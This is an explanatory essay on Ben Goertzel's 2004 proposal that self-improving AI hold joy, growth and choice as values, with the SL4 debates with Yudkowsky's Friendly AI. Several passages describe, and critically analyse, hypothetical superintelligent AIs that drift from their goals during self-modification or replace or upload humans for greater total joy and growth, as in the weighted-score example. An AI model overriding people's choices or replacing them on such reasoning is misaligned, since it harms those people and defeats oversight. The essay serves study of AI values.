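# Growth, Choice and Joy: Ben Goertzel's Proposed Values for Superintelligent AI

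## Background: the 2004 question of what values a superintelligent AI should have

In February 2004, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that the builders of self-improving AI give it three very general values (joy, growth and choice) instead of a specific duty to look after humans. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) called this the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth. He conjectured that such abstract values were more likely than any rule about humans to last while an AI rewrote itself into something far more intelligent than its makers.

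No superintelligent AI existed in 2004, and the programs then in use didn't raise the question of what values an AI should have. In the essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) pointed out that these programs worked in narrow domains under human operators, so when one did something immoral, the blame fell on whoever had set it up. An AI that chose its own actions would act on its own values, and someone would have to decide which values it started with.

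That essay, from May 2002, contains an early list of the values Goertzel wanted such an AI to hold. The February 2004 essay introduces the three-part principle. He returned to the subject in October 2004, 2006, 2010 and 2011, and later made the three values central to a practical philosophy he named cosmism.

### Goertzel and the SL4 list

Goertzel approached the question of what values a superintelligent AI should have as someone trying to build one. He had written several books on the theory of mind in the 1990s and served as chief technology officer of an AI company named Webmind, and by 2002 he was spending much of his time on a system called Novamente. It was designed as a network of semi-autonomous units, each holding a population of small software agents that worked on a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel hoped it would grow into a general intelligence. It was still far from that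 in 2002, when he reported that his team had to give its early prototypes the explicit goal of keeping themselves healthy so that they would treat using up all the available memory as bad from the start.

Much of the arguing took place on an email list called SL4, whose first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it as an offshoot of the Extropians list, an older forum for radical technology enthusiasts. By October of that year he was also a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in July. SL4 stood for "Shock Level 4", the level for the most shocking ideas. Yudkowsky (2000) explained that a person's shock level measured what they could calmly consider, so someone at level 2 could calmly consider exploring the galaxy. In a notice headed *SL4 chat on Sat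 5:30PM EST*, he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said its members preferred advanced topics to rehashing the basics.

A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 members regularly discussed whether a generally intelligent AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. Members also examined one another's designs. When Yudkowsky asked for an account of Novamente's goals in March 2002, Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, replied with a draft section from a book in progress. The 2004 essay grew out of this setting. In it, Goertzel answers several people who had posted on SL4, one of them known only as Metaqualia, and directs readers new to the field to a reading list before they start.

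### From self-modification to Transcension

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can think and learn across domains at least as well as humans do, though it need not work the way a human mind does. Because an AGI would be a program, it could in principle edit its own code, which people on the list called self-modification. If it used this to become more intelligent, the new version would be a better programmer and would find improvements the old one would have missed. In theory, repeating this process would make its intelligence grow exponentially.

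In a hard takeoff, an AGI of roughly human ability improves itself far past the human level in a short time. Some who thought this plausible expected it to take minutes or hours, while others expected years. Goertzel conceded in 2002 that nobody could estimate the exponent of the growth curve, and that some unforeseen limit might stop the process. He thought the plausibility of a hard takeoff alone was enough to make the question of values urgent.

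It also made the question harder, because an AI's goals are part of the program that the AI is rewriting. The AI might delete a moral rule its programmers had written, or keep the rule but reinterpret its words. For example, "Do not harm humans" could remain in the program through every revision while the system's notion of harm changed into something its programmers would not recognise.

Many on the list expected a larger event, the Singularity, to follow. Goertzel used the word for a point at which technology changes so fast that an individual human mind can no longer follow events even in outline. Extrapolated curves of technological progress put it around 2040 to 2060. Goertzel argued that once AGIs did most of the inventing, the slow pace at which people and institutions absorb new inventions would no longer limit progress. The Singularity Institute's bulletin for May 2004 used the word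 differently, defining the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, without reference to speed. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, listed brain-computer interfaces and genetic engineering among the possible routes to it.

Goertzel wanted a term for the 2004 essay that didn't emphasise speed, and chose "Transcension". He took it from the title of a 2002 novel by Damien Broderick and from the writings of the futurist John Smart. In Broderick's novel, a superhuman AI that rules the Earth decides that maintaining human lives is inconsistent with its other goals, and uploads everyone into digital form before moving on. Goertzel used the word more broadly, for any fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by advancing technology. His precedent was the arrival of language, civilisation and rational thought, which turned the experience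 of proto-human animals into human experience. Technology might produce another change of that size much sooner than evolution, which might need millions of years.

A Singularity is a fast Transcension. Goertzel thought a Singularity extremely likely, but a Transcension could also come from steady, linear progress, or even from progress that kept slowing down. He regarded the technologies as enablers and was interested in the new "order of being" they would make possible. The question of which values should guide the minds in that new order is much the same whether the change takes a week or a thousand years, but the speed affects how soon people have to answer it. Goertzel remarked that if the Transcension were 10,000 years off, nobody would need to fuss about it now.

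### Patterns and attractors

The argument relies heavily on two terms from Goertzel's earlier work. One is "pattern", which he defines as something that represents or produces another thing and is simpler than that thing. For example, a tiled floor may have a thousand squares, but the instruction "alternate black and white" is enough to lay all of them, so the instruction is a pattern in the floor. If the tiles had been laid at random, describing the floor would require listing every tile. Goertzel needed the idea because he interpreted "growth" as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, a definition that mentions neither humans nor living things.

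An attractor is a state or pattern that a changing system tends to reach from many starting points and then keep. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. In the strict mathematical sense, a system that enters an attractor never leaves it. Goertzel also counted patterns that are only very likely to persist, or that change slightly over time. He called a pattern a "universal attractor" if it arises in many different complex systems in many situations, and he suspected that joy, growth and choice were universal attractors.

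### Three possibilities

Goertzel described three possibilities that bear on whether it matters what values people give the first self-improving AI. First, there may be many different states that mind and reality could settle into after a Transcension, and choices made now may help determine which one. Second, everything may settle into the same state, or attractor, whatever anyone does beforehand. Third, a human-made Transcension may simply bring humans into a domain that many other minds already occupy, and how humans got there will hardly affect those minds.

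The choice of values matters only if a Transcension could lead to many possible end states. People then have to work out which values lead somewhere good, and whether the best achievable result is better than a world without a Transcension. If every path ends in the same state, or in a domain others settled long ago, the choice of values doesn't affect how good the world becomes. In that case, people should bring the Transcension about and let reality take its course if the result would be better than a world without one, and try to prevent it otherwise.

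Goertzel wrote that he had no idea how to assess the probabilities of the three possibilities. He went on to work within the first (at one point he calls it "Option 3", evidently a slip). This was reasonable enough, because if the first possibility is false, thinking about which values to choose is mostly wasted effort, but if it is true and nobody has done the thinking, the loss could be enormous. This reasoning leaves out the period before the final outcome is reached. Even if that outcome is the same whatever values we choose, the values of the AI in charge until then could greatly affect the people alive at the time.

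The first possibility also conflicts somewhat with the idea of universal attractors. If there is only one bowl, the marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, which corresponds to the second possibility. A choice requires several bowls, so that the starting point determines which one catches the marble. If joy, growth and choice attracted minds from every starting point, an AI would adopt these values without help, and its builders' decision would matter little. Their decision matters most if the attraction is strong enough to keep an AI that starts close to those values but too weak to draw in one that starts far away.

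### What Friendly AI meant by 2004

Yudkowsky had the best-developed answer on the list to the question of values. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the time it can make real-world plans to whatever level of intelligence it later reaches. This ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being too limited to get around it or believing something false. In Goertzel's summary of the design, the AI's top goal would be to be good to humans, and everything else, including its own survival, would be a means to that goal. The AI would learn from people what counts as Friendly, and Yudkowsky wanted it to treat what it had learned as hypotheses open to correction. By 2004 he was also describing the ideal as "humaneness", roughly what humans on reflection wish they were. The theory was still incomplete. In May 2004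 Emerson reported strong progress on a formal version, called the 2001 text an informal precursor, and said that the institute would not start building until it had proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

Goertzel had praised that text as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but still thought the plan would probably fail. Members of the list disagreed partly about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky (2000) described Goertzel as expecting an AI that grew smarter slowly and kept operating within a human economy. He hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree to design for the faster case anyway. By May 2003 Goertzel had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view and projected a "semi-hard takeoff". He told the list that its latest dispute was mainly between those who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected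 a gradual, "soft" one, which would leave time for regulation and peer review. Bill Hibbard firmly expected a soft takeoff. In a reply headed "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", Hibbard (2003) predicted years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, and called for both government regulation and AIs that learned to value human happiness. He said most members of the list wanted no regulation.

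The other dispute, which bears most directly on Goertzel's proposal, was over whether an AI's top goal would remain stable as the AI modified itself. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI whose top goal was Friendliness would change itself only in ways that served Friendliness. Goertzel thought it extremely likely that the goal would be lost or distorted, though he admitted that no one had a scientific or mathematical framework for calculating the odds. In a May 2002 exchange, preserved in a reply by Yudkowsky (2002), Goertzel compared the problem to weather. Rough arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s, and Goertzel expected intuitions about the stability of AI goals to hold up no better. The same warning applies to his own intuition that abstract values would last longer than concrete ones. He acknowledged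 this, calling his remarks speculation and saying that a better understanding would have to wait until there were moderately intelligent AGIs to experiment on.

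## How Goertzel arrived at growth, choice and joy

Goertzel decided which values he would give a self-improving AI without waiting for such experiments. In the middle sections of his February 2004 essay, he builds the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth one value at a time. He starts with happiness, adds growth because happiness alone could lead to a universe nobody would recognise as good, and then adds choice because happiness and growth together do not protect existing minds.

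### Abstract enough to apply beyond humans

A value system for the world after a Transcension must apply to minds and societies unlike any human ones, so it has to be very abstract. But a principle can be too abstract to give those minds any guidance. Goertzel therefore looked for principles that were extremely general but still reasonably clear. He set aside the many value systems whose holders would reject the idea of a Transcension outright, and considered only principles compatible with one.

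Goertzel's preference for general values goes back to the 2002 essay, in which he distinguished basic values from the rules people derive from them. Nearly all humans value human life, for example, yet most Americans accepted capital punishment while people in many other countries thought it barbaric. If cultures with the same biology and basic value can disagree that much about rules, an AI built on different principles from the human brain is unlikely to arrive at any particular human rule by itself. Also, a value that is basic for one kind of mind may be derived for another. For an AI whose basic value was life in general, "value human life" would be a derived rule, with roughly the status that "value cows" has among people.

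By 2004 Goertzel was sorting ethics into three levels: abstract principles, ethical systems that promote a principle in particular circumstances, and the rules those systems generate for specific situations. He regarded modern American ethics as one such system, a web of compromises that largely promotes happiness, progress and choice, and he expected a rather different web to replace it within a couple of hundred years, with or without a Transcension. He thought people could fairly judge such a system only by whether, as a whole, it tends to move toward its principle, and not by any single verdict. He thought humans could reasonably ask the same of superhuman minds, but nothing more specific.

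This is a modest request. For example, the principle alone isn't enough to determine whether a superintelligent AI would keep its promises to humans.

### Premises that reason can't supply

Reason can help people work out whether an ethical system serves a given principle, but Goertzel argued that it can't select the principle, because reasoning draws conclusions from premises and an ethical principle is a premise. People can defend a rule by appealing to a system, and the system by appealing to a principle, but eventually they have to stop and make what he called a "nonrational choice of premises". He chose to stop at abstract principles such as Voluntary Joyous Growth.

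He then asked where such choices come from. The philosopher David Hume traced them to human nature, the human version of animal instinct. Buddhist thinkers associate them with a higher self that recognises its connection to the rest of the universe. Goertzel thought both were partly right. He believed that some of what people find convincing in ethics reflects peculiarities of the human brain, and some reflects universal attractors. A universal attractor would give a principle a source outside human psychology, though it wouldn't make the principle logically correct. He also noticed that universal attractors might contradict each other, and he left open how to decide between them.

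Goertzel made the same admission in his later books. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) called freedom, joy and growth the values he had chosen for himself, and said they were defined only relative to the human cultural and cognitive patterns in his own brain. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that nobody can prove a value system correct by science or mathematics, and that a person or group can only adopt it or not.

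Goertzel acknowledged that he was projecting his own culture onto the future, which might explain why these three values seem convincing. They fit modern urban American ethics better than the ethics of, say, Arabia or China, because American culture emphasises individual choice, progress and pleasure. In his defence, he pointed out that America and similar countries were doing most of the work leading towards a Transcension, so perhaps it made sense that they had the philosophy best suited to one. This might explain why the first AGI would have American values, but it doesn't give a mind with a different history any reason to find them compelling, and a universal attractor would have to appear in such minds too.

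Goertzel therefore derives his values through a series of appeals to judgement. At each step he describes an outcome that the current version of the principle would recommend, expects readers to find it unacceptable, and adds a value to exclude it. The argument can persuade only people who share his reaction to those outcomes, though many probably do.

### From happiness to Joyous Growth

Goertzel started from Cosmic Hedonism, the view that the only goal is the greatest total happiness in the universe. It is attractive as a value for non-human minds because it is simple, applies to anything capable of happiness, and contains no rule specific to one culture or species. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of happiness, so Goertzel suggested that the goal should include understanding what happiness is. Future minds would first work this out and then maximise happiness.

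Goertzel's main objection was that, even if everyone agreed on a definition, the happiest possible universe might consist of a single massive wave of ecstasy, which he called the "universal orgasm". Thought, life and humanity might all disappear from a universe devoted entirely to pleasure, unless they happened to produce more pleasure than anything else could. Goertzel conceded that perhaps everybody wants this outcome in a sense, but he expected most readers to recoil from it. Metaqualia, the SL4 member mentioned earlier, was willing to defend something like it.

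People who value happiness highly have noticed the same reaction. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, observed that almost everyone is unmoved by the idea of "utilitronium", matter and energy converted into intense, undifferentiated bliss. One reason he gave is that if someone's matter became utilitronium, the resulting bliss wouldn't seem to belong to that person. A large rise in someone's usual level of happiness seems different because they would keep most of their values, memories and preferences.

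Goertzel dealt with static bliss by adding a second aim: "Maximize happiness but also maximize growth". He measured growth by new patterns, so unchanging ecstasy contributes nothing to it. An ecstatic universe that kept producing new patterns would still be acceptable. An AI can't always maximise both quantities at once, so in practice it would maximise a weighted average of them, and different weights would lead to different futures.

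Goertzel wrote that Joyous Growth rules out the constant ecstatic scream, but a weighted average doesn't guarantee this, because intense enough static bliss could make up for a complete absence of growth and still score highest. To exclude it, the builders would have to set a minimum level of growth or multiply joy by growth, so that zero growth made the total zero.

Growth also doesn't address the loss of self that Pearce described, because the principle requires more patterns without specifying whose. A universe of increasingly rich and joyful patterns could fully satisfy the principle even if it included nobody now alive and nothing they cared about.

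### Choice as protection for existing minds

Goertzel saw that Joyous Growth did not protect existing minds. It is consistent with painlessly destroying minds that are unhappy or insufficiently productive and replacing them with happier, more creative ones. Total joy and growth would rise, and because the destruction is painless, no suffering would count against it. Humans would be obvious candidates for replacement, since they are far from maximally happy. Goertzel accepted that this made the principle "definitively un-Friendly" in Yudkowsky's sense.

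Any principle that only adds up good things across the universe faces this problem. Under such a principle, each mind matters only as a place where joy and new patterns occur, so nothing is lost when a mind with more of them replaces it.

The third value, choice, changes this by giving weight to what the minds themselves want. The full principle is "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". Goertzel explained choice as the idea that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, even if they decide on unhappiness or stagnation. Under this principle, an unhappy mind's wish to go on existing is a reason not to replace it. In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, a chapter of his later cosmist manifesto, he observed that choice requires individual minds, whereas joy and growth could exist in a cosmos without them. Choice therefore comes closest of the three values to answering Pearce's worry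 about the loss of self.

Whether valuing choice protects existing individuals depends on how an AI interprets "maximize". If choice is a quantity to add up across the universe, an AI could increase it by replacing one mind with two, since two can make more choices. If choice means that each being decides its own fate, destroying a mind against its will is a loss that other minds' choices don't make up for. Goertzel describes beings choosing their own destiny, which supports the second reading, but his formula suggests a total. In his 2006 book, he wrote that valuing choice means valuing systems that guide their actions by modelling several possible futures. That doesn't settle the matter, because newly created minds could do this as well as old ones.

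### The three values in numbers

To compare the steps, suppose an AI can bring about one of three futures, and someone has scored each from 0 to 10 on growth, choice and joy.

| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static bliss | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans replaced by happier minds | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Humans kept as they choose | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Under Cosmic Hedonism only joy matters, so the AI picks static bliss, which scores 10 against 9 for replacement. Under Joyous Growth with equal weights, the AI replaces everyone, because replacement scores 18, while keeping humans scores 12 and static bliss scores 10.

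Now give joy and growth a weight of 1 each and choice a weight of *w*. Replacement scores 18 + *w* and keeping humans scores 12 + 9*w*, while static bliss stays at 10. The humans survive as they choose if 12 + 9*w* is greater than 18 + *w*, which means that *w* must exceed 0.75. (Dividing each score by the total weight would turn the sums into averages without changing the order.)

An AI that weighted all three values equally would keep the humans, by 21 to 19. If it gave choice only half the weight of the others, it would replace them, by 18.5 to 16.5. Both AIs would be following Voluntary Joyous Growth, because Goertzel didn't specify the weights. An AI that gave growth more weight would also have to give choice more weight to keep the humans. If growth counted double, for example, choice would need a weight above 1.125.

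The scores matter as much as the weights. Replacement gets only 1 for choice in the table because it overrides what the humans want. If the scorer gave it 9 instead, because the new minds would choose freely once they existed, it would equal the human future on choice and beat it on joy and growth. No weight on choice could then put the human future ahead. In a weighted average, one extreme score can also decide the result. If the scale had no upper limit and static bliss scored 30 for joy, it would win even with all three values weighted equally.

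### When one being's choice conflicts with another's

Goertzel didn't intend choice as an absolute rule. Human wills often conflict, so no AI could give every being what it chose. When two beings want incompatible things, Voluntary Joyous Growth favours the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth in the universe as a whole. For example, if two minds want the same supply of energy, and one would use it to make discoveries that delight many others while the other would use it to remain exactly as it is, the first gets the energy. This has some appeal as a way of settling disputes, because the outcome doesn't depend on which being is stronger or got there first.

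The conflict rule is hard to reconcile with the weights, though. In the numerical example, a high enough weight on choice saves the humans. But suppose a superhuman mind wants their matter and energy to create the happier minds, and the humans want to keep it. Their wills conflict, so the AI compares only happiness and growth, and replacement wins by 18 to 12 however much weight the AI gives to choice. In effect, the rule brings back Joyous Growth when people would most want the value of choice to protect them.

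Goertzel wrote that even if superhuman AIs calculated that joy and growth would benefit from using humans' mass and energy elsewhere, the choices of individual humans would still be "respected and figured into the equation". But a choice that is figured into an equation can be outweighed by other terms, so it isn't necessarily respected. This statement could be reconciled with the conflict rule if the rule applies only when the choices on each side roughly balance, as they do for the two minds competing for energy. The choices then cancel out, and the outcome depends on joy and growth. If billions of humans opposed a single AI, their choices wouldn't cancel out and the weighted total would apply. This seems the most sensible reading, but Goertzel didn't set it out.

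Goertzel knew that three values made for a complicated goal. In 2002 he admitted that the general values he wanted an AI to hold were imprecise and would often contradict one another, leaving difficult practical choices. In 2004 he suggested that this complexity might even make the principle a more subtle and fascinating attractor.

Goertzel gave a more practical answer in the 2006 book, where he described a good ethical system as one that tries to balance the three factors. He argued that choice and growth help each other, because minds that consider several possible futures tend to be good at generating new patterns, and only fairly complex systems can consider possible futures at all. If he was right, an AI would face fewer trade-offs than the example suggests, but it would still have to decide what to do about minds that chose not to grow.

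### Putting choice first

A different version of the principle, which Goertzel called Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, would protect choices much more firmly. It came out of his discussion of a proposal by Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of SL4. An AI following it would let minds have their choices wherever possible, and would consider joy and growth only when those choices conflicted. It would not override a choice that conflicted with no one else's, however much happiness that would create elsewhere. Joy and growth could still have a large influence, because conflicts would probably be frequent in a finite universe.

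Goertzel objected that putting choice first could leave every mind stuck. Suppose all the minds in the universe decide to live alone in simulated worlds and play video games. Because they no longer interact, their wills no longer conflict, and an AI that put choice first would never have a reason to consider joy or growth. The minds could forever make themselves unhappy and refuse every opportunity to grow. Goertzel preferred the flexibility of weighing all three values together.

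In the same example, the private simulations might score 3 for joy, 0 for growth and 10 for choice. An AI that put choice first would select them, since 10 is higher than the 9 for keeping humans as they choose. With weighted values, the simulations score 3 + 10*w* against 12 + 9*w*, so their total is higher only if *w* is above 9. Any weight between 0.75 and 9 avoids both the replacement of humans and the retreat into simulations. With these scores, the weighted principle doesn't need very precise tuning to give the result Goertzel wanted, although other scores could narrow the range or eliminate it.

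His objection is weaker than it first appears. Goertzel had said that beings should be free to choose unhappiness or stagnation, and the minds in the simulations do exactly that. He objects when all of them do it permanently, but a supporter of the choice-first version could reply that a choice still deserves respect when everyone makes it. The flexibility he preferred would also allow an AI to overrule people for the sake of growth. Someone worried about an AI imposing its own idea of a good life might well think that more dangerous than a universe of gamers, even unhappy ones.

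Goertzel presented his verdict as a personal judgement. At the end of the essay he admitted to "strong inclinations" towards both the choice-first version, which gives choice priority over everything else, and pure Joyous Growth, which omits choice. The principle he endorsed lies between these two.

### Does compassion follow from the three values?

Goertzel seriously considered including compassion, which he described as, in a sense, the root of all ethics. He left it out because he wanted a minimal set of principles and had come to think compassion would follow from the values he had already chosen.

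Goertzel argued that in a universe of beings that respect one another's choices and want to spread joy and growth, being good to others is generally an effective way to get them to contribute. He also argued that valuing choice would give an AI a reason not to dissolve and replace a "bad" mind, and he thought this would lead to an urge to help that mind grow and become joyful.

The argument from cooperation works best among beings that can help each other. In the 2002 essay, Goertzel asked why an AGI should particularly value humans if it were as far above them in intelligence as they are above sheep, ants or bacteria. Such an AGI might be able to create creatures as complex as humans with hardly any effort. It would gain little from human goodwill, so the benefits of cooperation would give it little reason to be kind.

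The argument about replacement is stronger, because it doesn't require the weaker mind to have anything to offer. If an AI wants more joy but can't replace an unhappy mind without permission, it has to help that mind to improve matters there. Respect for choice wouldn't be enough by itself, since an AI could respect a miserable being's choices by leaving it alone. The wish for joy and growth gives the AI a reason to help, and respect for choice rules out the easier option of replacement, but only if choice has enough weight. In the numerical example, an AI with *w* below 0.75 would replace the humans without violating the principle. Compassion towards existing minds therefore follows from only some versions of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

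Goertzel also looked for support in human evolution. In a small tribe, an individual benefits from keeping the others alive and healthy, whether or not they are relatives, so natural selection favours some kindness. He found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large society like modern America, where being kind benefits the individual less directly. He suspected that a society without compassion would collapse into anarchy and then into tribes, where compassion would evolve again. He acknowledged that this argument supports only a moderate level of compassion. It also concerns creatures that depend on one another to survive, and a superintelligent AI might not depend on others in this way.

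In October 2004 he tried a more general approach in *Universal Ethics* (Goertzel, 2004), basing compassion on what he called "continuous pattern-sympathy". A system has pattern-sympathy if a pattern that appears in it is then more likely to occur in the future than it otherwise would be. The sympathy is continuous if the patterns that last in the short term are generally the ones that last in the long term. Goertzel treated a mind as a bundle of patterns, each of which "wants" to perpetuate itself. If two minds share many patterns, the patterns in one will favour the survival of their near-copies in the other. He thought this explained why people's compassion is roughly proportional to similarity. People also care about those they have been closely involved with, which he attributed to patterns that emerge between them and also tend to persist.

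A pattern can be likely to continue without any mind wanting to help it continue, as the quotation marks around "wants" suggest, so this argument doesn't explain motivation. Evolution can explain it in animals, because genes that lead their carriers to help one another may spread. Goertzel added that compassion benefits those who have it once enough individuals do, since a compassionate individual does well among others of the same kind and badly among "nasty bastards". An engineered AI might have neither evolved this way nor developed among compassionate individuals. If compassion depends on similarity, an AI very unlike humans would also have little compassion for them.

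This derivation also starts from the persistence of patterns and doesn't use joy, growth or choice. When Goertzel brought the three values back in, he found that growth and choice limit compassion. If the universe can hold only a finite number of patterns, maximal compassion would preserve so many existing ones that new patterns couldn't form, which would stop growth. Maximal compassion also conflicts with freedom, because real choice includes the choice to be evil, at least towards oneself. Joy is compatible with maximal compassion. He concluded that the best level of compassion was above zero but below the maximum. He guessed that the average human fell somewhat below that level, though he said he couldn't prove this.

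Joy on its own leads to static bliss, but it is the only one of the three values that permits unlimited compassion. Goertzel added growth to avoid static bliss and choice to protect existing minds, and both give an AI reasons to be less than fully compassionate.

In the 2006 book, Goertzel reversed the earlier derivation and presented joy, growth and choice as ways of expressing a compassion already present in the universe. *Joy, Growth and Choice* defines compassion as valuing the three beyond the boundaries of one's own mind, body or self. By that definition, an AI following Voluntary Joyous Growth is automatically compassionate, because its goal covers the whole universe. But it could still sacrifice one being to increase the joy, growth and choice of others. Anyone who wants an AI to care about each individual therefore has a reason to add compassion as a fourth value, even though that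 makes the list longer.

### A later explanation of growth and choice

Seven years after the original essay, Goertzel (2011) admitted in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* that he had never had a "really crisp philosophical explanation" of why these three values were the basic ones, and he offered a new explanation. In this account, growth turns present possibilities into future realities, and choice selects which of the many possibilities happen. For example, growth turns a seed into a plant, and the seed's interactions with its environment determine which of many possible plants it becomes. Growth without choice might lead to "an undifferentiated flourishing of everything", while choice pares the results down to interesting structures.

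Goertzel considered adding the self to the list, or the more general value of reflection, which he defined as the appearance of the whole within the part. He decided that neither was necessary, because reflection is such a powerful tool for growth that promoting growth will also produce reflection, and reflection in an intelligent system produces a self. He had left compassion out for a similar reason.

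The explanation makes the pairing of growth and choice seem less arbitrary, but it changes the role of choice. In 2004 choice protected existing minds from an AI that could do better by replacing them, whereas in 2011 it selects among possible forms. In the seed example, a mindless environment does much of the selecting, and such selection could remove humans as easily as preserve them. The new account also explains joy much less fully. Goertzel wrote that joy "just is", then described it as turning possibilities into actualities and actualities into possibilities. This connects joy to growth and choice but doesn't explain why joy is a basic value, even though he had started from joy in 2004.

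## Goertzel's cosmism and the claim that the universe favours these values

Goertzel admitted that nobody can prove a value system correct, and that his own fitted the culture he lived in, but he thought joy, growth and choice were more than American tastes. In *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, an email sent to SL4 two weeks before the February 2004 essay, Goertzel (2004) described abstract ethical principles as specifying "what's desirable in the universe". The essay goes further and suggests that the universe favours the three values, in that it tends to produce and sustain them. If so, a mind with no human ancestry might come to hold them too.

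### Harmony with the universe

The suggestion came from Jef Allbright, another member of SL4, who pointed out that the universe grows, so valuing growth fits an ethic the universe already seems to follow. Goertzel agreed, and saw growth as an attractor in two ways. On the largest scale, a universe that is producing new patterns will probably continue to, because new patterns give rise to more. For example, stars made the heavier elements, which made planets and complex chemistry possible. Growth is also common in smaller systems, which makes it a universal attractor in Goertzel's sense.

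He looked for the other two values in the history of life. Creatures with strong wills evolved from creatures with weaker ones, survived because of their strong wills, and produced more creatures like themselves. Anyone who believes that humans have a greater capacity for joy than pigs, trilobites or rocks can see evolution as a movement towards more joy. Joyful creatures also interact with one another and produce more joyful creatures.

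From this Goertzel concluded that, all else being equal, an ethical principle is better if it is more in harmony with the attractors that guide the universe. He suspected that this rule might not add much to a test of which principles minds accept, because he believed that common attractors in the universe generally attract communities of minds too. Minds would then accept harmonious principles more widely and for longer anyway.

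The evidence for growth is fairly good, since an early universe of nearly uniform gas turned into one with galaxies, planets and living things. But an attractor is something a system reaches from many starting points, so a single history can't establish that growth is one.

The evidence for joy is much weaker. Goertzel compares humans with trilobites, but this compares only the most complex creatures alive at different times. Life began with organisms so simple that they could become much more complex but hardly any simpler. Even changes with no overall direction would eventually have produced a few complex creatures, while most organisms remained about as simple as bacteria. Evolution also increased the capacity for suffering, so if a growing capacity for joy shows that the universe favours joy, the same reasoning shows that it favours pain too.

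Choice raises a different problem. Evolution favoured creatures that had wills and used them for their own purposes, but Voluntary Joyous Growth requires an AI to respect the wills of others. A wolf can have a strong will without respecting the sheep's. Goertzel's evidence is about having a will, but humans would be protected from a superintelligent AI only if it respected theirs.

Goertzel also used harmony as an argument against Friendly AI. He thought that a plan to preserve humaneness at all costs contradicted a key principle of nature, that the old gives way to the new when its time has come. He acknowledged that technology could also be faulted for constantly interfering with nature. But he argued that while technology may violate biological nature, it continues the broader tendency that produced life from the chemicals of the early Earth. He saw a "quixotic" beauty in contradicting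 nature, and perhaps a greater beauty in breaking with its local patterns while staying in harmony with its global ones.

This distinction makes the rule hard to apply, because people can describe the same plan as following one tendency or resisting another. Humans and their wish to survive came out of the universe, just as stars did. Someone who wants to preserve humanity could say that living things everywhere try to survive, and that Friendly AI would continue this tendency on a larger scale.

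### From lasting patterns to compassion

In October 2004 Goertzel tried to show in more detail how an ethic could come from the universe. Writers such as Matt Ridley, in *The Origins of Virtue*, had explained kindness as a product of the evolution of "selfish" genes. Goertzel found this interesting but thought evolution and ethics both came from something deeper, which would exist in any sensible universe, whatever its physics.

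The first step is pattern-sympathy, the tendency of patterns to recur. A fair coin has none, because after five heads in a row the chance of another head is still one half. A field with a path worn across it has some, because each walker who follows the path deepens it, which makes the next walker more likely to follow it. A system may have pattern-sympathy only for certain kinds of pattern, as the field does for the walkers' path but not for their shadows.

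The second step is that this sympathy is continuous, so short-term survival is a guide to long-term survival. Goertzel's main example was natural selection. He defined the "potential" of a gene as its number of copies in the long-term future divided by its number now. Suppose two genes start with 100 copies each, and one increases by 10% every generation while the other stays level. After 50 generations the first has about 11,700 copies, so their potentials are about 117 and 1. If the rates stay the same, comparing the genes after a few generations is enough to predict this difference. Goertzel therefore preferred to describe evolution as "long-term survival of the short-term survivors".

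The third step moves from patterns to the minds that contain them. Many patterns, such as a language or a habit of reasoning, occur in more than one mind, and occurring in more minds makes them stronger. Given continuous pattern-sympathy, the patterns that last will be those that spread in the short term. Goertzel therefore expected minds to seek the survival and flourishing of similar minds.

This also gave Goertzel an answer to something that had long puzzled him about Buddhism, which teaches both that the world doesn't exist and that people should be compassionate to the beings in it. In his account, the world as such may not exist, but patterns do, and compassion arises from the way they persist.

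He added that a trait can outlast the genes that first produced it. Suppose a predator species shapes the evolution of its prey and then dies out. The prey remain, so an unrelated species may evolve features like the extinct predator's to hunt them. Goertzel thought compassion could persist in the same way, since a compassionate community rewards compassion in its members whatever genes produce it.

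The argument plausibly explains why compassion lasts where it already exists. It is less successful at showing that lasting patterns lead to compassion, because a pattern can spread through many minds without making any of them kinder. In a feud between two clans, for example, each killing makes the next more likely, and new members can keep joining for generations. Such a feud has as much pattern-sympathy as a tradition of hospitality. Similar minds also tend to want the same things, so similarity can make them rivals as easily as friends.

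Goertzel argued only that some compassion is natural and inevitable, not that everyone should be as compassionate as possible. He called his account "descriptive ethics" because it describes the ethics that seems to exist in the universe and explains why it exists. People have to add a value system to get any guidance from it. He doubted that abstract analysis could ever determine how bad eating meat is compared with spending spare money on a film instead of sending it to Darfur, or how important it is that humans survive the next million years.

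When he added his own values, he could ask how much compassion the universe and he himself should have to maximise freedom, growth and joy. His answer was the intermediate amount described earlier, because growth and choice both limit compassion. He drew the odd conclusion that if evil is incomplete compassion, it comes either from the universe's limited capacity or from the same tendency to grow that he wanted an AI to promote.

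The need to add a value system also weakens the February argument. Goertzel had criticised Friendly AI for resisting a universe in which the new replaces the old, but pattern-sympathy is a tendency for old patterns to continue. By October he was describing a universe with both tendencies, and harmony with the universe can't determine how to balance them. He used freedom, growth and joy to find the balance, so he can't cite the universe as independent support for those values.

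### Cosmism

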